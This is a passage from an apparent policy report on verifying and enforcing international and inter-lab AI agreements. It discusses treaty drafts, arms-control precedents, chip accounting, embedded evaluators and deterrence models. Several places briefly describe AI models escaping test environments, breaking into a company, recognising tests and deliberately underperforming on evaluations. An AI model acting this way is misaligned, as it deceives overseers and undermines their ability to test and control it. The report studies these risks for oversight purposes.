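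The US government also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he instead said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

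China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. In it, Xi only urges the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither article mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the session they had promised for November.

Disputes about chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

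The September agreement is plainly lawful, but it fails the other three tests. Neither government could recognise a breach, because the published text does not define an incident or clearly require anyone to report one. If a Chinese laboratory's model broke into an American company, the victim might notice, as Hugging Face did in July, but China could reply that the incident was too small to report. If the model escaped its test environment but stayed on the laboratory's own machines, probably nobody abroad would find out. A government caught hiding an incident would lose only some trust.

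The channel could still be useful. If a runaway American model attacked China's power grid, the US government would urgently want China to know that the attack was an accident, so warnings of this kind are self-enforcing. But a government has much less reason to report an incident that would reveal a secret model.

The other side also has to agree to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

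Negotiators could copy a better text from the nuclear industry, a convention that states adopted after Chernobyl in 1986. It requires a government to notify others when an accident may send harmful radiation across a border. It names the types of facility it covers and lists what the notice must contain, including the time, place and likely cause. An AI version might require notice within 24 hours whenever a model enters computers in another country without permission. Missing that deadline would be a breach, and the victim could often detect it.

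### A draft treaty to postpone superintelligence

At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes postponing AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until somebody can build it safely, which its four authors think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

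The draft's limits on training depend on computing power. The right-hand column shows roughly how many chips would reach each limit in 29 days, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Fewer than 10 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 10 to 1,000 |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than 1,000 |

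The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, although people could keep using existing models. MIRI's team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model. But the low limit means inspectors would have to look for clusters of 1,000 chips, which are much easier to hide than clusters of 100,000.

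Like SB 53's threshold, the upper limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. If these restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same hundredfold reduction would take about 11 years.

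The ban on research is the hardest part to enforce. A small team can have a good idea without leaving a trace in a data centre, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. In the United States, the ban would also raise free speech questions. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

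The coalition would monitor AI chips by locating existing ones, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones. MIRI's team considers this practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, but both governments could also gather evidence independently. A small council can change the rules quickly as technology advances, but if both members must agree before it acts, each can block a finding against itself. The agreement would then hold between them only if it were self-enforcing.

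The draft has to cover other countries too. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would put export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions on states that refused to join, and disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

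A treaty cannot bind a state that has refused to join, and the UN Charter forbids an armed attack on it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could at least promise not to veto such approval, but Britain, France and Russia have vetoes too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent, since nearly every country joined but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

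MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, so it would build up to the treaty in stages. This suits governments that distrust each other. If the first stage only required them to declare their chips, neither side would gain much by lying, and each could test the other's honesty before giving up anything important. But the stages would take time, and if training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^24 operations after a two-year build-up would match one that takes 9 × 10^24 today. The team also warns that while governments delay, chips may spread and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

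MIRI's team acknowledges the drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could expose secrets. The United States would give up its lead, which Anthropic's *2028* treats as a source of safety. Governments might also abuse their new powers over computing, though the team thinks the present course carries more risk of authoritarian rule. The team accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and it points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller dangers.

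Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 will think the treaty requires far too great a sacrifice. Even someone who puts the chance at 10% might object that the treaty has no obvious end, since nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that superintelligence was safe to build.

The treaty's most serious enforcement weakness is how quickly a party could leave. The treaty would stop large training runs but leave the chips intact. A government could expel the monitors from a data centre on its own territory and use 100,000 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The other side would have to detect this and respond within weeks. Until governments could respond that quickly, each would have to worry that the other might leave first.

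### Lessons from arms control

Three agreements on weapons show what can go right and wrong even when the text is precise.

| | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Russia | 193 states | Iran, six other countries and the EU |
| Began | 2011 | 1997 | 2015 |
| Main limits | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | No chemical weapons, and destruction of existing ones | Uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg |
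| Checks | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data, satellites | Declarations, routine inspections, inspections on request | Continuous monitoring of the main nuclear sites |

New START held for about a decade. The United States and Russia both met its limits by the February 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine had badly damaged relations. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty but promised to respect its numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

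A dispute about something else can end the inspections while both sides still say they accept the limits. The two countries could tolerate a few years of poor information because missiles take years to build and satellites can detect many of them, but rivals in AI could not wait nearly as long. A treaty on AI should therefore specify what the parties may do as soon as one of them turns inspectors away, whatever its reason.

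The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed every stockpile they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States finished in July 2023. The convention has worked less well against weapons that members do not declare. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. In 2021, four years after one of those sarin attacks, the other members suspended Syria's right to vote.

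Any member of the convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. New START avoided this problem by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year, which it could use without accusing anyone, and an AI treaty could do the same. The convention also bars members from selling certain chemicals to states that have not joined, and a similar rule for AI chips would give reluctant states a reason to sign.

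The Iran deal did well on definition and detection. It lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, which gave other governments time to respond. Its penalty was cleverly designed so that Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. If a party complained that Iran had broken the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

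The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. UN sanctions returned that September at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

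The Iran nuclear deal's main penalty was aimed at Iran, and nothing comparable deterred the United States from leaving. President Obama had also made the deal without the Senate's approval, as a political agreement, so President Trump could abandon it on his own. For an AI agreement between the United States and China to last, each country would need to hold something that the other would lose by leaving. Senate approval would make an agreement harder to drop after an election, but the United States still withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

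### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power, much of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a similar exchange could prevent a race for advanced AI. The leading country would share some of its discoveries, and the trailing country would stop pursuing the most dangerous kind of AI.

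In the model, two rivals build up knowledge over many rounds, and luck affects how fast each advances. New technologies bring benefits but sometimes cause harm that spreads to both rivals. The first to reach "transformative" AI gains a great deal, and the other suffers a loss. In each round, each rival chooses whether to do research and whether to share its findings, so it can punish a broken promise by racing again.

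The most useful result is that the leader should offer the follower knowledge rather than cash. Suppose the leader is four years ahead, and the follower can mount a serious challenge only while the gap is six years or less. Racing is worth 10 to the follower, and the leader offers it cash worth 2 a year to stop. While the follower stands still, the gap grows by a year each year, so after three years it reaches seven. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, because the follower is no longer a threat. Since the follower would collect only about 6, it refuses the offer and races.

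Suppose the leader shares discoveries that are also worth 2 a year and keep the gap at four years. The follower can return to the race whenever the sharing stops, so the leader has a reason to continue. After six years, the follower has gained more than it would have by racing. Paying the full amount at the start would not work either, because the follower could take the money and race anyway.

The size of the gap between the leader and a follower affects whether they can reach a deal. When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade a follower to drop out if the follower is far enough behind. When ordinary advances are valuable and coming first matters a great deal, a follower that is far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal, and one that is very close probably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Stafford and Trager conclude that a bargain is then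 possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. They don't translate this into months, so the model can't be used to judge whether the present American lead over China is within that range.

They also find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because a leader who hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it. That protection is weaker for AI, because a developer can benefit from a secret model by using it in its own research.

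The nuclear record partly supports this. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, and they credit civilian nuclear aid with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to go without them. They acknowledge that alliances also helped, and that some scholars blame civilian aid for spreading weapons technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

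Separating safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge would be even harder in AI, because a better training method improves medical models and hacking models alike. The leader could offer access to a finished model and keep the methods to itself. But the leader can cut off access, like cash, once the follower has fallen behind, as the US government did to foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June. A follower would be wiser to ask for things it could keep, such as chips, medical models it could run on its own computers, and methods for making AI safe.

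The deal in Stafford and Trager's model would require the United States to stop its technological lead from growing. American policy is moving away from such a deal. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

### One joint project or two that watch each other

The United States and China could keep separate AI projects and monitor each other's, or they could build advanced AI together. In a joint project, researchers from both countries would work on the same system, so it would be hard for either country to conceal progress or skip a test. Neither would need to fear the other finishing first.

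The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The two never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over when the leader should hand over its best models.

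Big scientific collaborations are also slow. American and Soviet leaders discussed a joint fusion project in 1985. In 2006, seven partners, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, signed the agreement to build the resulting reactor, ITER. Its managers now expect research to begin in 2034. Slowness might be welcome in a project to build superintelligence, but it would tempt a partner to start a faster project at home.

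For that reason, each government in a joint project would still have to monitor the other to check that it was not secretly running a second project, using what its researchers had learned in the first. The host country could also seize the computers, and a successful project could give its members a decisive advantage over everyone else. MIRI's team rejects the idea for a more basic reason, arguing that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI.

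Separate projects under mutual monitoring would reveal fewer secrets than a joint project and need no agreement on what a shared system was for. Both sides could still race again, which makes the arrangement less stable in a crisis but also lets each punish the other. Since a joint project would need most of the same monitoring, the two governments would lose little by starting with separate projects. They could still work together on narrower tasks, beginning with the tests for advanced models that Bessent had hoped to exchange in Shenzhen.

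## Checking whether the parties comply

Verification means whatever the parties or a third party do to find out whether everyone is keeping an agreement. How well it can work depends mostly on what the parties have promised. Two governments can more easily check a ban on training huge models than a ban on using a permitted model for certain purposes. Training a huge model takes a building full of chips and as much electricity as a town, but a forbidden use may leave no trace except the words that staff typed.

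### Which promises are easiest to check

The table ranks four promises from easiest to hardest to check, assuming that a party would hide a breach if it could.

| Promise | What observers have to establish | What a breach leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a limit | That no large group of chips worked together for weeks | Buildings, chips, heat and power use |
| Every model passes its tests before deployment | That the developer ran the right tests, properly, on the right model | Test records and the model itself |
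| A model is not in internal use | That no copy is doing the developer's own work anywhere | Logs, and a little computing on ordinary servers |
| A model serves only permitted ends | What people ask the model to do, and why | The content of their requests |

A month-long run of 10^26 operations would need 100,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. The 1,000 chips that would reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty draw no more power than a large hospital, so observers could easily miss them.

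Tests are harder to observe from outside, but a developer whose model has passed wants everyone to know, so it has a reason to let observers repeat the tests. To show that it later deploys the same model, the developer can give them a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. The hash changes if anyone alters the files, but reveals nothing useful about their contents. It is harder to establish that a model that passed the tests is safe.

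To verify a promise not to use a model internally, observers must show that no such use is happening, and a breach may be small. One copy of a large model can run on a server or two, among thousands doing permitted work. Alder's power use will look much the same whether it is running only safety tests, as it says, or using the model for research.

Restrictions on what an AI may be used for are even harder to check, because observers would need to read the requests and judge the motives behind them. A request to find weaknesses in a piece of software could come from someone who wants to repair it or attack it. Reading every request would also expose customers' private data and a government's military plans.

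Drafters can sometimes make a promise easier to check by rewording it. Alder and Birch's draft allows only safety tests during the 75-day wait and requires that they run on machines with no outside connection. An inspector would struggle to confirm the purpose of each test, but could check that no cable connected the machines to an outside network.

### What each method can show

Some methods of verification are already in use, while others exist only as designs or small experiments.

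| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How much computing power a party has | What the chips are doing | Partial, through sales records and export controls |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how busy | Small sites, and the difference between training and ordinary use | In use |
| Inspections | Which chips are at a site and how they are connected | Sites that nobody declared | Routine for nuclear and chemical plants, only designed for AI treaties |
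| Records of computation | Whether a training run matched its description | Computing on chips outside the system | Designs and small experiments |
| Chips that report their use | A chip's location and some of its software | Anything an owner does after bypassing the feature | Basic features exist, the rest are designs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, research and intentions | What staff don't know or are afraid to tell | In use |

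**Chip accounting** works because only a few factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but small errors matter. Suppose two countries have 10 million AI chips between them and their records miss 1% of them. Those 100,000 chips would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a month. To rule out a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, the records would have to be accurate to one chip in 10,000. Present records are far less accurate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000.

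Finding existing chips would take several methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspicious sites.

Satellites can photograph a new data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the size of the largest data centres. Electricity data may also give clues about what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips that train one model tend to pause and restart together, and Meta reported in 2024 that this could make a data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts. An operator could hide the pattern with batteries, or by giving idle chips pointless work.

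Inspectors could compare the serial numbers of the chips at a site with a declared list. They could also examine the cables, because chips used together to train a model usually need much faster connections than chips used to answer users' questions. If a treaty limited the speed of connections between groups of chips, a monitoring device on the cables could check compliance without reading the data.

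**Records of computation** would let inspectors check a training run after it had finished. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer would keep a record of the data and code it used. Inspectors would take snapshots from a random sample of chips and re-run short stretches of training to see whether the declared data and code produced them. If the developer had trained a different model, the results wouldn't match. The scheme depends on chip accounting, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

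**Reporting hardware** is partly available. Some AI chips can produce a signed record of the basic software they are running. Software can also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server whose location is known. If a reply through fibre-optic cable takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because light travels roughly 2,000 kilometres through the cable in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind. A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, and rivals would have to trust that the owner had not tampered with the chip.

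People can reveal things that leave no physical trace, such as a new training method or the purpose of a project. Inspectors can interview researchers separately and compare their answers. But the people on a large project can keep its secrets for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989, about 15 years after the programme expanded. Whistleblowers also face very different risks in California and in China. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a breach.

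In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical review, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches to check compliance. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. They warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. With most of what exists today, a government can estimate how much computing power a rival has, but the methods for determining how the rival is using it are mostly unfinished.

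### When inspections reveal too much

A more basic obstacle, which better instruments would not remove, is that monitoring can endanger the inspected side. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to be intrusive enough to prove compliance, but not so intrusive that it makes that side easier to defeat. If the least monitoring that would reveal a breach is more than a state can safely allow, there is no deal, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

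One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors needed access to military and government sites to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but the same access could help the United States attack the regime. Iraq's fear of this had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

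AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. An inspector who counts missiles doesn't learn how to build them, but one who reads a developer's training code may learn methods that a rival can use the same week. If Chinese inspectors picked up methods that saved their country four months of work, an American lead of seven months would shrink to three. A full list of data centres would also give targets to any state planning the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

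Engineers have proposed several ways to prove compliance while revealing less:

- **Managed access.** Inspectors choose which rooms to enter at random, and the host may cover sensitive equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows this.
- **Information barriers.** A sealed device makes a measurement and displays only a yes or a no. Britain and Norway built prototypes for nuclear warheads, in which a light would confirm that an object matched its description without revealing its design.
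- **A neutral data centre.** Both sides check the building and its computers. One side then brings in its model and training records, the computers re-run the samples or tests, and only the result leaves the building.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** A developer proves mathematically that a calculation followed a rule, without revealing the data that went into it. For large models this is still impractical, since producing the proof can take thousands of times more computing than the calculation itself.

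A neutral data centre looks the most useful for AI, because it could run almost any test and the computers already exist. But each side would suspect the other of having hidden a way to copy the files in the hardware. None of these methods helps against a site that nobody declared. They also work only for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a model completed 100 of 200 tasks, so they can't settle whether Birch's worry about a model is reasonable.

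When checking compliance requires secret information, the parties need a person who can see it and publish only a conclusion. Companies began trying this in the autumn of 2026.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises about pacing. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wants outsiders to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

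METR may publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legal advice and model architecture as examples. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

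In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which differ a good deal in what they allow.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it may examine | What limits its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, with six staff for four months | It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
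| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with METR setting the priorities | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and some of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | It cannot publish results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

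In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff won't have this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

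Apollo won the right to explain publicly what it could not assess, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can also publish which access requests OpenAI declined. These rights matter because a rival could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

The evaluators' independence varies too. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff, though it doesn't pay them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion, so it is evidently under little pressure to please OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosures of conflicts of interest and cooling-off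 periods among its protocols. Still, both companies chose their own evaluators, and no law stops either from dismissing them.

None of these evaluators can halt a deployment. Transluce comes closest, because it will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, that committee can stop a model's release.

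METR's first results show that an evaluator with good access can publicly disagree with the company it evaluates. On 5 November it published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing it had started a 75-day wait, that wait would have ended more than five weeks before the review appeared.

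The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The terms for the report let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also acknowledged that the evidence was open to several interpretations.

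More access can therefore mean more redaction. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the researchers had relied solely on the company's internal report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal.

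Rivals would need different terms from the ones these companies have agreed. Birch needs to hear within days whether Alder has used a particular model for research, not a long public report on Alder's safety culture. An evaluator under Transluce's terms could not publish that about an internal-only model. Birch also needs a promise precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is ahead of the science, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

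### Models that are harder to oversee

Evaluators also have to test models that may behave differently when someone is watching. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An advance agreement can't rely on such evidence, because someone has to judge the model before deployment.

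In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This weakens agreements that rely on tests, especially those that lift a restriction after a reassuring result. A model that completes 95 of Alder and Birch's 200 research tasks, just short of the trigger, may have deliberately performed below its ability. It is also a problem for proposals such as Pachocki's, which would let developers cross a capability limit once they can monitor their models well enough, because evidence of adequate monitoring is becoming harder to obtain.

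Negotiators could rely more on facts that can be checked without the model's cooperation, such as how many chips it trained on, which machines hold copies and who has used them. They could also require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable and to let evaluators check that it still matches what the models do.

Evaluators could also look at earlier stages of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who can compare versions from different stages of training are more likely to see when a bad behavior began.

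### Ten inspections instead of one

Any single check may miss a breach, so the parties will want to repeat it. Suppose Alder secretly uses a new model for research throughout its 75-day wait, and an inspector visits once a week. Each visit has a 20% chance of exposing the breach. If the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of n visits exposes it is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^n

The visits have to be unannounced, or Alder could stop the research the day before. The inspector also has to visit the right site. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 30% chance that Alder is doing the research at a secret site that the inspector never visits.

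| Visits | Chance of exposure if the inspector visits the right site | Chance of exposure if there may be a secret site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |

Ten visits fit into the wait, enough to make inspection a strong check rather than a weak one if the inspector is in the right building. If there may be a secret site, no number of visits can raise the chance of exposing a breach above 70%. Whistleblowers would help more than extra visits. If Alder's staff also have a 30% chance of reporting the breach wherever it happens, ten visits and the whistleblowers together would expose it 74% of the time. With a $3 billion deposit and $2 billion to gain, deterring Alder takes a chance of exposure above 67%, which ten visits would reach only with the whistleblowers' help.

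Repeated visits also produce more false alarms. If an inspector has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a breach on each visit, nearly one in five waits in which Alder complies will include a false alarm. Suppose Alder cheats in 10 waits out of 100 and the inspector catches it every time. About 16 of the other 90 waits would still include a false alarm, so most accusations would be wrong. The laboratories should therefore respond to an alarm with a closer inspection within a day or two, and leave the deposit alone until a second check confirms the breach.

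## Making a breach cost more than it gains

Detecting a breach deters only if a penalty follows. The penalty, multiplied by the chance that it is imposed, must exceed the gain from the breach. That chance is lower than the chance of detection, because a regulator may notice a breach and decide not to act, or act and lose in court.

### How large a fine would have to be

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue normally earns about $10 billion in 75 days. If releasing a model 75 days too early raises its sales by a tenth over that period, it gains about $1 billion. The table compares this gain with the maximum fines in the three main AI laws.

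| Law | Maximum fine | How long the developer takes to earn it | Chance of paying that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes | None is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 32 minutes | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | Two in three |

California would have to prove about 1,000 separate violations to cancel the developer's gain. The European fine is large enough to deter a breach only if the developer expects to pay it soon. A company that values money a year from now at 90% of money today would treat a $1.5 billion fine due in three years as $1.1 billion, and the chance of paying would have to rise to about 91% for the expected fine to match the gain.

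These figures overstate the gain because they ignore the cost of running the model. If the developer keeps only half of the extra revenue, a one-in-three chance of the full European fine is enough to offset the gain. But the figures also leave out customers who stay after the 75 days and the benefits of internal use. A developer that secretly uses a forbidden model for research may earn no extra revenue at first and still gain months on its rivals.

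Legislators could raise the fines. If the developer had only a one in ten chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, a fifth of its annual revenue, to deter a breach worth $1 billion. But no fine can take more than a company owns. If a developer worth $30 billion has the same chance of paying, no fine will deter it from a breach worth more than $3 billion.

### The threat to race again

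Rivals can also punish a breach themselves by dropping their own restraint. Suppose that in each period a company gets R if both comply, T if it cheats while its rival complies, and P if both race. As in the prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each company values a payoff one period away at d times its value today. If it always complies, it gets

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

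Suppose instead that it cheats, and that its rival takes k periods to notice and then races for good. The cheat gets T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

(T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k) / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each period before its rival notices, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterwards.

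With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is a half. If d is 0.9, then d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so the agreement survives a delay of six periods but not seven. Complying is worth 30 in total, and the value of cheating rises with the delay:

| Periods before the rival notices | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 28.7 |
| 7 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 38.7 |

If each period is a month, the rival has half a year to notice a breach. A company with a monthly d of 0.9 is very impatient, valuing a payoff a year away at only 28% of the same payoff today. A developer might be that impatient if it expects AI to transform the market soon, or expects the agreement to collapse anyway. The agreement could survive a delay of 13 months if d were 0.95, but only three months if d were 0.8.

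Sharing the gains of restraint helps as much as patience. If the two companies raised R from 3 to 4, perhaps by pooling some of their safety research, the agreement could again survive a delay of 13 months. If a more powerful model raised T from 5 to 9, the agreement could survive a delay of only two months.

Racing forever is an extreme response to a breach, and a dangerous one if inspectors sometimes raise false alarms. The companies could race for a fixed time and then go back to complying. How long they would need to race depends on how quickly they notice a breach:

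| Periods before the rival notices | Periods of racing needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 21 |

Rivals who can detect a breach quickly can therefore use a mild penalty and recover from mistakes, while those who detect it slowly have to threaten something close to permanent racing. Either way, the penalty also harms the public, because racing brings back the danger the agreement had reduced.

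### When nobody is left to punish

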